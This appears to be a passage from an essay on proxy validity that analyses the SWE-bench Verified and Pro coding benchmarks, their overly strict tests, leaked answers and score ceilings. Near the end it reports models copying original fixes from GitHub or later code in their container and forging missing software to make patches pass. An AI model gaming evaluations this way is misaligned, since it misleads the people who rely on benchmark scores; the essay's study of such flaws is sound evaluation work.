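It would be simpler to ask first whether the proxy ever tracked the target in ordinary use and whether it would respond if the target changed, and then go through the four types. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers the first question but not the second, so shoe size would pass it at a school with pupils of many ages. A fifth type would add little for anyone who asks both questions first, but it would probably be worth adding for people who only consult the list, even though it would blur the name.

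## Two coding benchmarks judged by both views

Even the people who built a proxy can find it hard to tell whether it ever tracked its target. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation.

Both benchmarks are built from bugs and feature requests that programmers have already resolved in open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the model never sees, most of them written by the programmers who made the original fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and check whether the patch solves the problem, while others already pass and check whether the patch broke anything else. A patch earns credit only if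 it passes every test, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Verified has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates after three developers had reviewed each one. The makers of nearly half the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reported less checking than that. Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, with longer descriptions. Scale AI, the data company behind Pro, promised code "that models have not yet seen" when it launched the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025).

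The score is a proxy in two steps. Passing the tests stands for fixing the problem, and fixing many such problems stands for the ability to do software engineering without help. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) ties that ability to the company's assessment of how dangerous its models might be. The research organization METR compared passing the tests with doing acceptable work by paying four maintainers of three of Verified's projects to review patches for 95 of the tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that many pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, that pass the tests would not be accepted into a project's main code.

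### OpenAI's audit of Verified

Over six months the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they reported.

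The reviewers found serious problems in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests pass only patches that share particular details of the original fix. One such task asks for a diagram tool to use type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not in the description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. For example, one original change repaired three separate faults in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

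OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, because the code and its fixes are public. It had one model question three others about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. The questioning shows that models had memorized some answers, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

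The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct patches make models fail, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of such tests than the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so if the reviewers were right, the minimum for the whole benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

These counts come from OpenAI, which chose the tasks, hired the reviewers and sells models that compete on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might gain from retiring it, because a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better.

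*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) comes closest to an outside check. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models from different companies judge whether a competent developer's correct patch could fail each task's tests, and flagged a task only if both judged that it could. They flagged 117 of Verified's 500 tasks (23%). On tasks whose tests were already known to be fair or too strict, the method caught 89% of the too-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Many of those classifications came from OpenAI's annotators, so the check isn't fully independent.

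They also had a language model loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed, and 61% passed. Some of that gain comes from making the tests easier. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected had missed a case that the removed requirement covered.

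In September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows this rating next to its earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, so the rating is not another count of bad tasks.

### How high an honest score can go

A score is honest if the model worked only from the description and the code, without remembering the answer. A test that rejects some correct patches may accept others, so honest patches may pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. If they pass with probability p, the highest expected honest score is 83.6 + 16.4p percent. If none can pass, p is 0 and a perfect programmer would score 83.6% by solving the other 418 tasks.

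| Assumption | Highest honest score on Verified |
|---|---|
| No honest patch passes any of the 82 tasks | 83.6% |
| The same, but the 7 tasks with miscellaneous problems are fair | 85.0% |
| A third of honest patches pass the 82 tasks | 89.1% |
| No honest patch passes any of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged | 76.6% |

The figure in the last row is probably much too low. The 30 best public submissions pass 31% of the flagged tasks on average, or about 36 each. Memorization may explain some of these passes, but not necessarily many. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human annotators had called fair and that nearly all the top submissions solve. Models apparently tend to make the same choices as the original programmers, perhaps because the models follow the conventions in the surrounding code.

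The best score has since passed 83.6%. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model averaged 93.9% on Verified over five trials, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Since 93.9% is about 470 tasks, Mythos Preview must have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed tasks, or 63%, even if it solved all 418 others.

A score above the ceiling therefore shows that the model passed flawed tasks, but not how it passed them. It may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the code or remembered it from training. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too harsh.

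Anthropic argues that memory is not the main reason for the improvement. It had a model estimate how likely each patch was to be memorized, using signs such as verbatim code and distinctive comments, and dropped any task where a patch by any of the compared models looked memorized. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. This is decent evidence that Mythos Preview is the better programmer, but weaker evidence about the ceiling, because such a filter might miss a model that remembers only a name. For example, GPT-5.2 could recall edit_only from published release notes without having copied any code.

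The ceiling applies to tests that are too strict, but tests can also be too lenient, so even a modest score may be too high. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for Verified that rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed. Its researchers first had to revise or remove new tests in 53 tasks because they were tied to how the original fix behaved. *TestJack* (2026), an automated audit of passing attempts, refuted only 61 of 805 on Verified, which lowers the average score from 80.5% to 74.4%.

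### The audit of Pro

Scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks), while a separate review by human engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%).

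A task counts as "broken" if its tests are too strict, its description omits something the tests check, its description is misleading, or its tests cover too little of the requested work. The first three problems lower scores and the last raises them. The human reviewers put 9.4% of the benchmark in the last group and the agents put 4.1% there, so most of the breakage lowered scores. The agents found about 170 other tasks that could fail a correct patch, and the humans found about 180. If no honest patch passed those tasks, the highest honest score would be between 75% and 77%. The best model's reported score is 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 of them.

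Others have reached different counts of Pro's faulty tasks. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and called 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% as too strict, though there is no set of Pro tasks known to be fair on which to test the judges. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed or dropped 480 tasks, or 66%. Most of that team works for Scale AI, which made Pro, so the highest figure came from the benchmark's own makers. It is so high partly because it includes tasks whose only fault was in the grading software. The team classified 403 of the 480 as having defects that make correct patches fail, and 56 as having defects that make a task easier or let incomplete patches pass.

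Pro's solutions also leaked, though not mainly through training. Some models looked up the fix on the internet or in later versions of the code, which were stored in the container where they worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro for this reason. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original fix from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks are worth almost 16 points on Pro.

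### One flaw that grew, or two flaws

The strict tests in Verified have hardly changed since 2024, but models have improved. A strict test changes a grade only when the patch is correct, so it lowers a weak model's score only slightly. If strict tests are spread evenly over the tasks, a model that can fix 20% of the problems loses 3.3 points to them, and one that can fix everything loses 16.4. A defender of the range-relative view would say that this is a single flaw, present from the first day, that mattered little until models scored high. *A benchmark is a sensor* argues similarly that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to abilities near that level.

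The effect on rankings fits this reading well. If one model solves 100 of the 418 fair tasks and another solves 200, the weaker one can't overtake the stronger even by remembering the answers to all 82 flawed tasks. Near the top, a few remembered answers can reverse the order. A model that solves 410 fair tasks and remembers 10 flawed ones scores 84.0%, while one that solves all 418 and remembers none scores 83.6%. Verified could therefore rank the best models wrongly even though the same tests rank weak models correctly.

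The checking had a similar limit. Dan and colleagues first had a language model compare Pro's descriptions with the tests and original fixes, and it flagged 161 tasks. They then found problems in 39 more by studying strong models' failed attempts. Some defects showed up only when a capable model wrote a reasonable patch and the tests rejected it. The developers who screened Verified in 2024 could not have run this second check because no models were that capable yet.

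On the separate-category view, strict tests and leaked answers are two failures, because either could have happened without the other. The tests are strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. The answers leaked because the code is public and companies train models on public code. The two failures also distort different parts of the range. Remembering an answer helps only a model that would otherwise have failed, so on fair tasks it raises weak models' scores most, whereas strict tests lower strong models' scores most.

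Suppose a model can fix a fraction *a* of the problems and remembers the answers to 10% of them. Suppose also that 16.4% of the tests are strict, meaning the model passes them only if it remembers the answer, and that ability, memory and strictness are independent of one another. The model passes the 10% of tasks it remembers, and it passes the rest when it can fix the problem and the test isn't strict, so its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.836 × *a*. The 10% is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure.

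| Problems the model can fix | Score with strict tests only | Score with leaked answers only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | 28.0% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 33.4% | 46.0% | 40.1% |
| 90% | 75.2% | 91.0% | 77.7% |
| 100% | 83.6% | 100% | 85.2% |

A model that can fix 40% of the problems scores 40.1%, because the two errors nearly cancel. Anyone who checked the benchmark on models like this one would call it accurate. If the benchmark's makers then repaired the strict tests but not the leaks, this model's score would become less accurate, rising to 46.0%. The makers couldn't predict this just from knowing the range over which the score was accurate. They would have to know that there were two faults.

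Two other results favor the separate-category view. Aggarwal and Hu sorted Verified's tasks by difficulty and found that, at every level, the top submissions' solve rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on unflagged ones. If strict tests were only a problem of difficulty, the gap should have shrunk among tasks that were about equally hard. Dan and colleagues repaired some of Pro's descriptions without changing the hidden tests. In one task, the tests required a program to report an application as "Sample", but the original description led models to report "Sample.app", and no model configuration had solved it. After the engineers added the missing rule to the description, all five systems they tried solved the task, so the result changed because of the description rather than a change in the range of models.

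A defender of the range-relative view can reply that whether a model has seen the answer is part of its state, so Verified was accurate only for models that hadn't. This is the same reply as in the wedding ring case, but it is more useful here because someone can cut off network access and see which successes remain. However, they would have to suspect a leak before thinking of that test.

The two faults have separate causes, but they are worse together. OpenAI found that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details that the tests required and the description left out. A strong model gains little from remembering the answer when the test is fair, since it could have fixed the problem anyway, but memory may be the only reliable way to pass a strict test. Leaked answers could therefore begin to decide the ranking of the best models just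 as their ability to fix problems stopped doing so. The range-relative view is right about when this happened but misses one of the reasons.

After Dan and colleagues' repairs, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of Pro's remaining 642 tasks, so strict tests no longer limit scores much. Dan and colleagues also cut off the internet during the test, and they graded each patch on a clean copy of the code because some models had forged missing software to make their patches pass. They acknowledge that none of this stops a model from remembering a fix it saw in training. The fixes in Pro are older than the models, so some of the 99.4% may still come from memory.
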